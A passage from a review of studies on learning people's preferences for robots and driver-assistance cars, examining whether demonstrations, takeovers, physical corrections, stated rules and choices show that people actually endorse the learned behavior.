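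That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Participants might like the system's tables more than the displaced copies, because a random displacement looks like a mistake, while the system might put a fork in a different but equally sensible place. They might also like them less, because the copies keep the person's own plates and cutlery, and the system may choose ones she dislikes. Showing participants the system's tables would have resolved this.

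In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar et al., 2021), people demonstrated the order in which they preferred to do the steps of two assembly jobs. The researchers inferred a reward from one job, with features that included physical and mental effort, and used it to predict the order in the other. They didn't tell participants about this link and called the jobs A and B, so participants had no reason to make their choices match. This is a careful test of whether a reward carries over to a new task, but the researchers compared the predictions with what people did, so the test doesn't show whether people would want a robot to help in that order. Someone who fits the hardest part first to get it out of the way might prefer a different order if a robot could fit that part.

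The studies so far differ in what a favorable rating could show.

| Study | What people provided | Inferred reward | Source of the goal | Ratings of someone else's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palan and colleagues | Demonstrations, with or without choices | Yes | Experimenters | No |
| Jonnavittula and Losey | Demonstrations | Yes | Experimenters | No |
| Jain and colleagues | Choices and adjusted movements | Yes | Participants, within set tasks | Yes |
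| Kapelyukh and Johns | Example arrangements | No | Participants | Yes |
| Newman and colleagues | Example arrangements | No | Participants | No |
| Nemlekar and colleagues | Demonstrated order of work | Yes | Participants | No |

Only the first two studies infer a reward from full demonstrations and have the demonstrators rate the behavior optimized under it. They are also the two that assigned the goal. None of the six studies has people demonstrate their own goals and then compare behavior optimized under their own inferred reward with behavior optimized under someone else's, without being told which is which.

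### Recent household and assistive studies

Newer studies of household robots often ask outsiders, rather than the person whose preferences the robot is supposed to learn, to judge the results. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) had 108 online raters look at how somebody had arranged objects, write a summary, and judge which of four systems had best continued the pattern. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a system has picked up a visible pattern, but the raters can't know whether the owner likes the pattern or put the cereal on the top shelf only because it fitted there.

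*LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalized robots, uses 37 preferences that its researchers selected. They asked 15 people how plausible each preference was in a household and how closely the matching demonstration resembled what a person would naturally do. They say these ratings do not replace studies with real robots or over longer periods. The plausibility ratings also don't show whether anyone in the study held the preferences.

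*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a study design closer to everyday use. Care providers teach a pair of robot arms over three visits and invent their own tasks on the last one. The researchers plan to measure acceptance, trust, workload, and how well participants can predict the robot's performance. Measuring prediction as well as approval is useful because a care provider who likes what she has seen but can't tell what the robot will do next doesn't have a good basis for endorsing it in a new situation.

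### Learning from rankings alone

Many people who would benefit from an assistive robot can't easily steer one, so some researchers do without demonstrations. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024), 14 people taught a robot arm how to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught a small social robot gestures for happiness, sadness and anger. Participants ranked three movements at a time by preference, and the software inferred a reward from the rankings. They spent five minutes with each of three methods for choosing which movements to show.

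One method picks the movements whose ranking would reveal the most about the reward. Another searches near the movements that the person has ranked highly, so its suggestions improve, but they can become too similar to tell apart. The researchers' new method combines the two. It received the highest average rating for ease of use, 5.50 on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 5.13 for the first method and 4.87 for the second. It also received the highest average rating for how much the robot seemed to adapt, 5.18, compared with 4.48 for the first and 4.69 for the second.

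These ratings don't seem to reflect how well each method learned the reward. In simulations with eight features, the closest number tested to the study's four for the arm and six for the gestures, the informative method estimated the reward as accurately as the others. But the movements it showed were no better than average, while those from the other two methods improved as they learned. People who used it would have kept seeing mediocre handovers and had little reason to think the robot was adapting to them. They could press a button to see the movement the robot predicted they would like best, but the questionnaire covered the teaching and had no separate item for that final movement.

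A robot can therefore have a good estimate of someone's reward and still give her the impression that it isn't listening. The reverse seems possible too, since steadily improving suggestions could win over someone whose reward the robot has estimated badly. So the ratings Dennler and colleagues collected are evidence about which way of teaching people prefer, but only weak evidence about whether they endorse what the robot learned.

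How a robot learns may still affect whether people accept it at home. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), a follow-up that also uses handovers, examines how the learning process affects people's view of the robot. It cites earlier findings that people value control over how a robot helps them and can experience fully autonomous help as a loss of agency. Someone might like every handover an autonomous robot makes and still prefer a robot that lets her decide how she receives a cup.

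## Takeovers and physical corrections after learning

In the few studies that recorded both interventions and ratings from the same people, fewer interventions usually went with higher ratings, but some people intervened less and liked the system less, and many approved of a system that they still corrected. Engineers often report a fall in interventions as a gain in satisfaction, assuming that people who approve of what a car has learned will leave it alone.

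### Following gaps learned from manual driving

Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows down to keep a gap behind the car ahead. Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control*, learned the gap from demonstrations and then let drivers correct it. Five people with 2 to 10 years of driving experience followed a lead car by hand in a simulator, on four five-minute drives at different speeds. The researchers used IRL to infer a reward that depends on the car's speed $v$ and its distance $g$ from the car ahead. For each speed, they looked up the distance with the highest reward:

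$$g_{\text{desired}}(v) = \arg\max_g\, r(v, g)$$

The result is a table of preferred gaps for the cruise control to maintain. The table leaves out most of the reward. Two drivers who both prefer 40 meters at a certain speed would get the same entry, even if one barely minds 30 meters and the other hates it.

During a trip, corrections change the table but not the reward. If the commuter presses the accelerator to close the gap and lets go at 30 meters, the software takes 30 meters as her preferred gap at that speed. If she is still closing in when she lets go, it instead estimates the gap she will coast to. It then smooths the neighboring entries and keeps all entries within safe limits. After each trip, the full design also infers the reward again, using the takeovers as new demonstrations.

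Zhao and colleagues compared four versions. In the preset version, drivers chose a gap of one, three or four seconds, much as they would in an ordinary car. The IRL version used each driver's own table. The researchers tested each of these with and without learning from the pedals, once behind a lead car whose speed pattern the driver had already met and once behind a new one. Averaged over the two drives, the drivers spent these percentages of the time on the pedals:

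| Driver | Preset | Preset with pedal learning | IRL | IRL with pedal learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 17.4 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 26.2 | 7.0 | 28.7 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 10.2 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 28.2 | 12.7 | 15.6 | 10.1 |
| Average | 20.3 | 8.2 | 14.5 | 7.5 |

The paper's summary reports a reduction of "up to 62.8%," which is the average fall in pedal time from the preset to IRL with pedal learning. IRL alone reduced pedal time by 28 percent, and pedal learning alone reduced it by 60 percent. With pedal learning, starting from the driver's inferred gaps reduced pedal time by less than one further percentage point. Three of the five drivers spent less time on the pedals when pedal learning started from the preset.

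IRL looks more useful if we count presses instead of measuring time. Drivers pressed a pedal 10.7 times a minute with the preset, 6.4 times with IRL, 6.3 times with the preset and pedal learning, and 4.1 times with IRL and pedal learning. All five pressed less often when pedal learning started from their inferred gaps, but they held the pedal longer each time, about 1.1 seconds instead of 0.8. It isn't obvious which measure is better, since one long, gentle press may bother a driver less than several short ones.

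Drivers 1 and 3 spent more time on the pedals with IRL alone than with the preset, which doesn't fit well with Zhao and colleagues' assumption that "drivers are comfortable with their own driving style." These drivers may have wanted a different gap when the car was in control, or the table may have summarized their driving poorly. The researchers interpret the fall in interventions as greater satisfaction, but they didn't collect ratings, so the study can't separate these explanations.

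### Reasons for taking over

In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) tested whether drivers who intervene more are less satisfied. Seventeen Porsche employees commuted for a week in cars that controlled their own speed but left the steering to the driver. The system kept to the speed limit, slowed for bends and roundabouts, and followed other cars, but it did not learn. After each intervention, drivers recorded a voice note about what they had done, why, and what they had wanted the car to do.

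The drivers intervened 3,335 times over 4,334 kilometers, or about once every 1.7 minutes. When the researchers weighted each driver equally, 54 percent of interventions were due to personal preference, such as wanting to go slightly faster on a straight road. Another 28 percent were responses to traffic that the system wasn't designed to handle, 12 percent corrected bad map or sensor data, and 2 percent were accidental. So a car that treated every pedal press as a preference would often infer preferences the driver doesn't have. If the commuter brakes for a red light on Monday, the car might slow down at the same place on Tuesday when the light is green.

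Only about 1 percent of interventions adjusted how the car followed other traffic, which is the behavior Zhao and colleagues' system tries to learn. That figure excludes changes to the system's own gap setting, which drivers may have used instead of the pedals.

Drivers who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied with the system (a rank correlation of −.60), and all 17 agreed that having to intervene less would make them more satisfied. This supports using intervention rates as a rough measure of satisfaction. But the voice notes may have strengthened the relationship, because drivers who intervened more often also had to explain themselves more often.

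Schwager and colleagues also found a significant correlation for interventions in situations the system was designed to handle (−.53), but not for interventions in other situations (−.32). They suggest that drivers are more forgiving when a system isn't designed for the situation. That seems plausible, but with only 17 people, the two correlations are too close to establish that they really differ.

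When asked whether they were satisfied with the car's behavior in situations where they had not intervened, thirteen drivers said yes, three were neutral and one said no. Not intervening was therefore a fairly good sign of approval for most drivers, but not all.

### Speeds learned from interventions

In their 2026 simulator study, Schwager and colleagues built a version of this system that learns from interventions rather than manual driving, because people may not want an assisted car to drive as they do. The system learns a speed for each place on a particular route, without inferring a reward. One reason for this design was an earlier finding that drivers consistently intervened in certain bends but not in similar ones. A reward based on general features such as speed and curvature could not easily represent that difference.

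Suppose the car plans to drive at 70 km/h, and the commuter uses the accelerator to hold it at 90 from the 100-meter mark to the 200-meter mark. The software assumes that she reacted late, so it stretches her intervention backwards:

$$d' = d - \alpha\,(d_{\text{end}} - d)$$

Here $d$ is a position during the intervention, $d_{\text{end}}$ is where the intervention ended, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The new section starts at 50 meters and still ends at 200. The software moves the start by at most the distance covered in three seconds, and moves it less near sharp bends. It then adjusts the speeds so the new section joins smoothly with the driving before it.

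The software also assumes that people overreact, so it averages her speed with the planned one:

$$v_{\text{new}}(d) = \frac{v_{\text{planned}}(d) + v_{\text{driver}}(d)}{2}$$

Finally, the software smooths the result, so on the next drive the car does about 80 km/h on this stretch. If she pushes it to 90 again, it will do about 85 on the drive after that. If she instead changes the speed with the lever that sets the target speed, the software copies the change in full.

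Forty-three regular users of driver assistance tried the system in a moving simulator, on a 4.5-kilometer country road that took about three and a half minutes to drive. They drove twice with the ordinary version, intervening whenever they liked, and once without intervening, then filled in questionnaires. They then repeated the procedure with the learning version, which started with what it had learned from their second drive and updated its speeds after each further drive. Both times, people answered the questionnaires after a drive in which they had experienced the system's behavior without intervening.

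| Measure | Ordinary version | Learning version |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time with any intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Time on the pedals | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Time with a changed target speed | 39.76% | 12.42% |

Part of the fall in interventions comes from how the researchers counted them. With the ordinary version, someone who added 5 km/h to the target speed counted as intervening for as long as the change lasted, and had to add it again on the next drive. The learning version saved the change, and only new changes counted as interventions. A car that only saved the lever position would also have reduced the measured interventions.

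The time people spent on the pedals is a better test of whether the learned speeds suited them, and it fell by 46 percent. It probably couldn't have fallen to zero in so few drives. Because of the averaging, the commuter's car is still 10 km/h too slow after one update and 5 km/h after two, so she still has a reason to press the pedal. A person can also keep correcting a system because she is pleased with how it is learning.

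Participants always used the ordinary version first, because the learning version needed their interventions from it. They therefore knew the road and the simulator better when they rated the learning version. The researchers told participants that the systems adjusted to drivers' preferences, but not how the versions differed. Someone who expected the system to adapt may have rated the ordinary version lower because it made the same choices on every drive. Order and expectation could therefore explain some of the rise in satisfaction, but they seem less likely to explain all of the fall in interventions, which was already significant after one update. A group that used the ordinary version throughout would have shown how much interventions fall through habituation alone.

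The individual ratings show that drivers' satisfaction does not always match how much they intervene. Overall, 34 drivers rated the learning version higher, six rated it lower, and three rated the two versions the same. But only three drivers preferred the ordinary version's speeds, so at least three liked the new speeds better and still rated the learning version lower overall. Several drivers blamed the lack of explanation mentioned earlier. The display might show a limit and a target speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of an earlier correction.

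The statistical test for interventions also implies that 42 of the 43 drivers intervened less with the learning version, so at least five of the six who rated it lower overall must have intervened less. A company that tracked only interventions would have counted these drivers as successes.

The system also learned from accidental interventions, and drivers found it irritating to undo the results. Schwager and colleagues therefore want future versions to ignore interventions that a driver doesn't repeat. That would prevent many errors, but a driver with a real preference would have to correct the car several times before it responded.

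### Corrections as a biased sample

Even deliberate corrections give a misleading picture of what someone wants if they are the only evidence. In *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026) recorded one experienced commuter overtaking on a French highway. The driver made one trip by hand and another with adaptive cruise control, pressing the accelerator whenever it felt too slow. On a third trip, the driver had to let the cruise control handle every overtake.

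The researchers sorted 140 overtakes from the first two trips by how strongly the car accelerated. In 61 of the 88 manual overtakes, the driver hardly accelerated, usually because the car was already going fast enough to pass. The same was true of only 3 of the 52 overtakes in which the driver overrode the cruise control. A system that learned from the overrides alone could wrongly conclude that this driver nearly always wants to accelerate when overtaking, because the driver had no reason to press the pedal when the cruise control was doing well enough.

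Xu and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by training their model on manual driving and overrides together. Their model predicts the acceleration the driver would choose, without inferring a reward, and they tested it by comparing its predictions with recorded driving. The driver never rode with the new system, so the study couldn't test whether the driver would override it less often or rate it higher.

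### What a push teaches a robot arm

A person standing next to a robot arm can correct it by pushing it. Most arms that allow this give way and then return to their planned path. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead treat a push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward. The robot bends its planned path around the push to estimate the path the person would have preferred. It then updates its weights by nearly the same rule as Jain and colleagues' software, but while it is still moving:

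$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

Here $\xi_R$ is the robot's planned path, $\xi_H$ is the estimate of the path the person wants, and $\alpha$ sets how much the robot learns from each push. Suppose the robot is carrying a mug, and its path scores 0.3 for closeness to the table. Someone pushes the arm down, which raises the score to 0.5. If $\alpha$ is 2, the weight on closeness rises by 0.4. The robot plans the rest of the movement with the new weight, so it stays low after the person lets go and would do the same over a second table.

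The reward comes from corrections and from the robot's starting weights, without any demonstrations.

Ten people tested the method on a robot arm that carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another, and moved it over a laptop in a third. Each person also worked with an arm that gave way to pushes but didn't learn. The researchers chose the goal, showed people the desired path, and asked them to achieve it with as little physical interaction as possible.

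With the learning arm, people used less force, spent less time pushing and got closer to the assigned goal (p < .0001 for each). The researchers had asked everyone to push as little as possible, so a lack of pushing isn't evidence of approval. But they gave the same instruction for both arms, so the difference in effort still shows that learning helped.

| Scale or statement, out of 7 (higher is better) | Arm that didn't learn | Arm that learned |
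|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot was a good collaborator | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its response to corrections was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its response to corrections was unsurprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The differences on the first three scales are very large, but they are partly due to how the questions were worded. One of the statements about understanding was "The robot learned from my corrections," which was false for the other arm by design, so people who rejected it were describing the robot correctly. The learning arm's scores of around 5 are better evidence of how people felt about it, and they suggest moderate approval.

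The learning arm was no easier to predict. One participant said that after a hard enough push "it would seem to fall into another mode." The Porsche drivers complained similarly when their car departed from the speed shown on the display. In both cases, people could like the new behavior without knowing what the system would do next.

### Corrections that need correcting

A push can also change a feature that the person didn't mean to change. Someone who pushes a mug towards the table may tilt it as well, and the robot will learn that she wants it tilted. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) reports the same ten-person study and a second one that tests a remedy. After each push, the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. If the push raises closeness to the table by 0.2 and changes the tilt by 0.1, the robot learns about closeness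 and ignores the tilt.

Twelve people corrected a robot arm under both rules, when it carried a cup too high and then when it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features were wrong, updating one weight at a time produced a more accurate reward. When only the height was wrong, it preserved the cup's angle but left the robot further from the assigned height than the original rule did.

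Participants thought the new rule interpreted their corrections better (p = .031) and left them with less to undo (p < .01). But they didn't push the robot for significantly less time or with significantly less force, and they were no more likely to say they had successfully taught the task. They also knew which rule the robot was using, which could have affected their ratings.

Measures of force and time alone would have shown no benefit from a rule that people found less frustrating. These totals can include both pushes that fix the robot's original mistake and pushes that undo what it learned earlier. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a clumsy user had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 moments per task under the original rule and 3.56 under the new one. The simulated user wanted the same thing in both cases, so a higher intervention rate can be due to the learning rule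 rather than a worse starting reward.

### Demonstrations, corrections and choices together

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) infer one reward from all three kinds of evidence. A neural network scores the robot's situations directly, so engineers don't have to choose the features. The researchers train the network to score each demonstration above slightly altered copies of it. They also train it to score each correction above both the part of the robot's movement that the correction replaced and altered copies of the correction.

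The treatment of corrections assumes that people show the robot nearly the best way to act, not just a better way than its own. *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of eight people who supervised simulated robots, gives a reason to doubt this. It found that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections, when judged against a fully trained reference. People tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, so a correction may show that they wanted something to change without showing what the robot should have done.

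Fifteen people tested Mehta and Losey's method on a real robot arm. Five taught the arm to carry a cup close to a table, five taught it to keep away from the person teaching it, and five taught it to scoop and pour. Each person used this method and three others, and gave six pieces of feedback to each. For Mehta and Losey's method, these were two demonstrations, two corrections and two choices. Two of the other methods could learn from demonstrations and corrections, and the third used two demonstrations and four choices.

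People agreed more strongly that the robot had learned the task correctly with the new method than with any of the three others. The robot's behavior was also closer to the assigned goal, although not significantly so in every comparison. People preferred to use the new method again over two of the others, but those two took more than 15 minutes to teach and train, compared with about 10 for the new one, so the preference may partly reflect the shorter wait.

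The test with people can't show how much the corrections contributed, because the four methods also learned in different ways. Mehta and Losey's simulations isolate the effect of corrections better, because they gave the same method six pieces of feedback in different combinations. Corrections alone led to better behavior than demonstrations alone, and a mixture of all three kinds of feedback did best. Mehta and Losey think corrections helped because each one responded to what the robot had just learned, while the demonstrations all came before it had learned anything.

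Participants could have corrected the robot when it used either of the two methods that learned from both demonstrations and corrections, but they chose to keep demonstrating the whole task. After two demonstrations, the robot was still so far from what they wanted that they didn't think it was worth correcting. Because they made no corrections, counting corrections alone would have given these methods a perfect score.

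### What it can mean when nobody intervenes

Researchers disagree about what a system should learn when a person doesn't intervene. Schwager and colleagues describe an earlier method, expert intervention learning, that treats every stretch without an intervention as good behavior and reinforces it. Xu and colleagues discard the overtakes in which their driver accepted the cruise control's behavior, because they think only a pedal press shows what the driver wants. Losey and colleagues' robot also learns nothing when no one pushes it, because $\xi_H$ and $\xi_R$ are then the same path and the weights don't change.

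Ignoring the times when a person doesn't intervene is safe, but it discards possible evidence about what she wants. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) argues that when people can give several kinds of feedback, the kind they choose is itself evidence. For example, switching a robot off instead of correcting it suggests that a correction wouldn't have been enough. By the same reasoning, someone who does nothing may have decided that the robot's behavior is acceptable. But this inference assumes that she noticed the behavior, knew she could change it and would have taken the trouble to do so if she objected.

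The effort of intervening can be enough to hide a clear preference. *MILE* (2025), a method for learning from interventions, includes this effort in its model of the person. When intervening takes a lot of effort, people do it only if they expect a large improvement. As a passenger, the commuter scores her usual trip at 0.8, the halfway trip at 1.6 and the calm trip at 2.4. Suppose she corrects the car only when she can gain more than 1. She would correct a car that drives her usual trip, because switching to the calm trip gains her 1.6. She would correct neither the halfway car nor the calm car, even though she scores the calm one 0.8 higher. The lack of a correction therefore shows only that the car is within 1 of what she wants, while a rating could show which of the two cars she prefers.

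Indifference also produces silence. If the commuter doesn't care whether the car drives in the left lane or the middle one, she won't correct it, however easy that is. A system that treated her silence as approval of the left lane would learn a preference she doesn't have. The car might later give up something she does care about, such as a smooth ride, to stay in that lane.

Inattention makes a ride without an intervention weaker evidence that the car's reward is right. Suppose a researcher gives the reward an even chance of being right. When the commuter is paying attention, she leaves the car alone on 95 percent of rides if the reward is right and on 40 percent if it is wrong. One ride without an intervention then raises the chance that the reward is right to 70 percent. If she spends half her rides looking at her phone and never intervenes on those, the two rates become 97.5 and 70 percent,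 and one such ride raises the chance to only 58 percent.

People may also hold back from correcting a system because they are still learning about it. In pilot tests for their road study, Schwager and colleagues found that new users drove cautiously and needed to get used to the system before they corrected it. In a short study with beginners, researchers could therefore record few interventions and mistake unfamiliarity for approval. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) points out that people who have already corrected a robot might assume it won't make the same mistake twice, which could also lead them to wait. If the robot updates its behavior only occasionally, they may not know whether their last correction worked.

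A driver who has given up on correcting a car can look just like one who approves of it. The ordinary Porsche system discards a driver's change to the target speed when the car reaches a new limit. A commuter who adds 5 km/h after every sign may eventually decide that it isn't worth the bother. Her intervention rate would then fall while her opinion of the car got worse. If the researchers had given her a new version in the meantime, they might wrongly credit that version with the drop.

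Changing the situation can help separate these explanations.

| Why she doesn't intervene | If correcting becomes much easier | If the car offers her a better ride |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | She still leaves it alone | She may switch, but is content either way |
| Indifference | She still leaves it alone | She has no preference on the features she doesn't care about |
| Effort | She starts correcting it | She switches |
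| Inattention | Little changes | She may not notice until the car asks her |
| Resignation | Little changes until she sees that corrections work | She switches if she believes the offer |

None of these responses is certain, and a single person may have several reasons for staying silent on the same trip. Asking directly is simpler, if the researcher asks soon enough. The drivers in the road study gave one answer to cover every moment of a week in which they hadn't intervened. The researcher would learn more by asking after a particular bend whether the driver liked how the car took it or hadn't been watching.

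## Stated preferences compared with demonstrations and choices

Asking people what they want avoids having to interpret their silence, but their answers may not match what they do or what they choose. The commuter might say she never wants to get close to another car, leave short gaps when she drives, and then choose a ride that gets close once because it saves her three minutes. A car could learn a different reward depending on whether it learned only from her words, her driving or her choice.

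### A survey about driving and being driven

In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian surveyed 352 people at Florida Atlantic University and online. They asked people how they drive and how they expect a self-driving car to drive. Each answer scored 0 if cautious, 0.5 if moderate and 1 if aggressive. For example, someone who typically drives more than 5 mph over the limit on the highway scores 1 on that question. Six items made up the score for the person's own driving, and six matching items the score for the car.

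| Group | Own driving, average score | Self-driving car, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.482 | 0.381 |
| Women | 0.470 | 0.336 |
| Men | 0.497 | 0.439 |

Craig and Nojoumian conclude that most people want a less aggressive version of their own driving, and the university's press release, *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021), repeats this. But the averages don't show how many people wanted it. The average would have fallen by the same 0.1 if a third of the participants had wanted a car that scored 0.3 lower than they did and the rest had wanted an exact match. The statistical test also treated the two sets of scores as if they came from different people. Since every participant gave both scores, the researchers could have counted how many scored the car lower than themselves.

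They also say that how aggressive a car people want depends on how aggressively they drive, and give the difference between men and women as an example. But men and women differed by only 0.027 in their own driving and by 0.103 in what they wanted from a car, so something other than driving style probably explains most of the difference in what they wanted.

Trust in the technology may explain part of the difference. Among people who said they trusted or somewhat trusted self-driving cars, the two scores did not differ significantly, and Craig and Nojoumian infer that these people want a car that drives as they do. The lack of a significant difference in a smaller group is weak evidence for a match. But Tolbert and Nojoumian (2026), in *Analysis of Cross-Cultural Trust and Vehicle Operation Metrics for Self-Driving Cars*, found the same pattern among 157 people in the United States, Germany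 and Panama. They had predicted it because they theorized that people who trust automation see less need for extra safety margins.

Both surveys compare one self-report with another. Nobody rode in a car, and the researchers didn't observe anyone's driving, so a person who misjudges her own driving will also misstate how far the car should depart from it. The scoring is so coarse that someone who drives 25 mph over the limit and wants a car that goes 6 mph over would score 1 both times, as if she wanted an exact match. The word "expect" is also ambiguous, because a person may expect a self-driving car to obey the speed limit without wanting it to.

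### Rules, choices and a drive in one study

In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019) had the same people set rules for a robot, choose between paths it could take, and then drive it themselves. The 31 participants, mostly from the University of Waterloo's engineering faculty, worked with a simulated robot that carried materials around an industrial site. They set rules by drawing one-way and two-way roads, zones for the robot to avoid, and zones where it had to slow down on a map. The robot had to be able to reach every work area and could never cross the assembly line, but participants could otherwise set as many or as few rules as they liked. They set between 10 and 38, averaging 21.

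Participants then made as many as 20 choices, each between two paths for the same delivery. At first, one path followed all their rules and used their roads as much as possible, while the other departed from them in some way. The screen showed how long each path took and which prohibitions it broke. The path the participant chose was one of the two options the next time that delivery came up.

The software used these choices to estimate how much each rule mattered, measured in seconds. It assumed that people prefer the path with the lowest cost:

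$$C(P) = t(P) + w \cdot \phi(P)$$

Here $t(P)$ is the time that path $P$ takes, $\phi(P)$ counts the stretches of the path that each rule applies to, and $w$ lists each rule's penalty per stretch, which is negative for roads because people want the robot to use them. Suppose the obedient path takes 100 seconds and the alternative takes 80 but crosses four stretches of a zone to avoid. A participant must value avoiding each stretch at no more than 5 seconds if she picks the alternative, and at 5 seconds or more if she keeps the obedient path. This penalty is an inferred reward with the sign reversed, but it comes from written rules and choices rather than demonstrations.

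Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative. On average, they took the alternative in 44 percent of choices and abandoned the path that followed their rules at some point in 62 percent of the deliveries they saw. The 62 percent is a better measure of how often people's choices departed from the rules they had written. The 44 percent is not a rate of rule-breaking, because some alternatives only used a road less and some choices were between two paths that both departed from the rules.

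Someone choosing at random would accept half the alternatives, and would almost certainly accept at least one out of 20, so these figures alone don't show that people were weighing rules against time. People who had written more rules abandoned the obedient path on more deliveries (a rank correlation of .51), which is better evidence. Four people each made choices that were inconsistent under the model. The other 27 may also have made careless choices, because a model with so many weights can fit many mistakes.

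A check from a later study would have helped. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), participants read a profile of a traveler and judged whether the traveler would choose a plan that met their initial requirements or one that didn't. Some of the plans that broke a requirement made up for it with something the traveler valued, according to the profile. Others, the decoys, offered something the profile gave no weight. A participant who accepts the decoys as readily as the real trade-offs is not weighing what the traveler gains. But the participants were judging for someone else, so their answers don't show what they would want themselves.

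Under the written rules, Wilde's robot took 1.81 times as long on its deliveries as it would have without any rules. After the choices, it took 1.55 times as long. Some of this improvement was built into the method, because the software started by giving every rule the maximum weight, so the choices could relax rules but never tighten them or add new ones. Almost half the participants said they wanted to change their rules during this phase, which the system didn't allow. Some may have accepted a path that broke a rule because they had drawn the rule badly, though they would not have traded a well-drawn one for time.

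Ten participants had used the system once before. The link between writing more rules and abandoning more obedient paths was absent in this group, and Wilde and colleagues suggest that these people better understood what their rules would do. Ten people are too few to establish this, but it fits with a master's thesis on the same research, *Assessing user specifications of robot behaviour for material transport tasks*. In it, Blidaru (2019) concludes that inexperienced users generally had difficulty writing efficient rules and judging how well they had done. Participants were nonetheless fairly confident. After each phase, they rated how well they had specified the robot's behavior, and the average ratings were between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10, though after the choices some may have been rating the revised version.

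At each choice, Wilde and colleagues also asked participants how acceptable both paths were. In the final phase, participants steered the robot from one place to another and could follow or break their own rules. The paper doesn't report the acceptability ratings or whether participants followed their rules when driving, so the published results compare what people wrote with what they chose, but not with what they demonstrated.

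The acceptability ratings would have shown whether people endorsed the paths they chose. Some participants were frustrated because both paths contained something they disliked. Someone who would rate two paths 2 and 3 out of 10 makes the same choice as someone who would rate them 8 and 9, but only the second person is happy with the result.

The drive would have been harder to interpret. If a participant had steered through a zone she had told the robot to avoid, she might have been willing to break that rule to save time, or she might have trusted herself, but not the robot, to watch for people there.

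### Why words, choices and actions differ

People who state a general rule usually don't say what they would give up to keep it. As a passenger, the commuter gains 0.8 for each minute saved and loses 1.0 for each close approach. A trip that saves 6 minutes with one close approach therefore scores 3.8, compared with 2.4 for the calm trip, and she would choose it even though she said she never wanted to get close to another car. She was sincere, but she was probably thinking of trips like her usual one, which has four close approaches and scores only 0.8. Software that treats her rule as absolute will find that her choice conflicts with it, though she may see no conflict.

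A person's choices also depend on the available options and what she knows about them. Wilde's participants wrote their rules without seeing how much time each one would add, but saw the duration of every path when they chose. The software also drew a small random sample of deliveries and picked the one where the alternative path would save the most time, so participants saw some of the most tempting exceptions first. They would probably have kept to their rules more often if the alternatives had saved only a few seconds. Some participants also said they had rejected a path because it broke both a minor rule and a major one, but would have accepted breaking only the minor one. A system given only the rejection could overestimate how much the minor rule mattered.

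A demonstration is also limited by what the person can do and attend to at once. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave 216 demonstrations to a robot arm, with a goal that weighted several features equally. When the researchers asked people to focus on the feature that the robot did not understand, their movements became less constrained on the other features. A robot that did not account for this shift in attention could infer that the other features mattered less to the person. Effort can have a similar effect. Writing a rule that sends a robot on a long detour takes a few seconds, but demonstrating the detour requires steering the robot the whole way.

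### Later studies with more than one kind of evidence

Later studies tend to collect only part of this evidence from each person, or to assign the goal. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), participants gave 25 demonstrations in a simple world of colored tiles and then made 25 choices between pairs of trajectories. The screen always showed how much each color was worth, so any conflict between a person's demonstrations and choices had to come from mistakes. Knowing the reward lets researchers estimate the rationality coefficient β separately for each kind of evidence, but they can't tell from this study whether people would demonstrate and choose differently when pursuing their own goals.

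Mehta and Losey also collected demonstrations, choices and questionnaire answers from the same people, but they assigned the task, so participants never stated a preference of their own to compare with what they did.

Two studies of spoken or written preferences leave out demonstrations. One of them, *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), had people teach a robot both by choosing between movements and by commenting on them, then asked which method they preferred. Their answers compared the teaching methods, so they don't show whether a person's comments and choices favored the same behavior.

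In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), people looked at pictures of different settings and described how fast a robot should move, how far it should stay from people and obstacles, and whether it should take a short or a long route. Language models turned the descriptions into rules, and participants judged the rules and the explanations that came with them. The robot did not act on these preferences during the user study. Approving a written rule only states a preference again, and Wilde's participants often chose against rules they had written themselves.

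Among the driving studies, Vasile and colleagues' motorway experiment comes closest, because participants demonstrated how they would want an automated car to drive and also named a preferred style after riding in one. But they were not offered several rides to compare, so their answer was still a stated preference, although one based on experience.

### When agreement is good evidence

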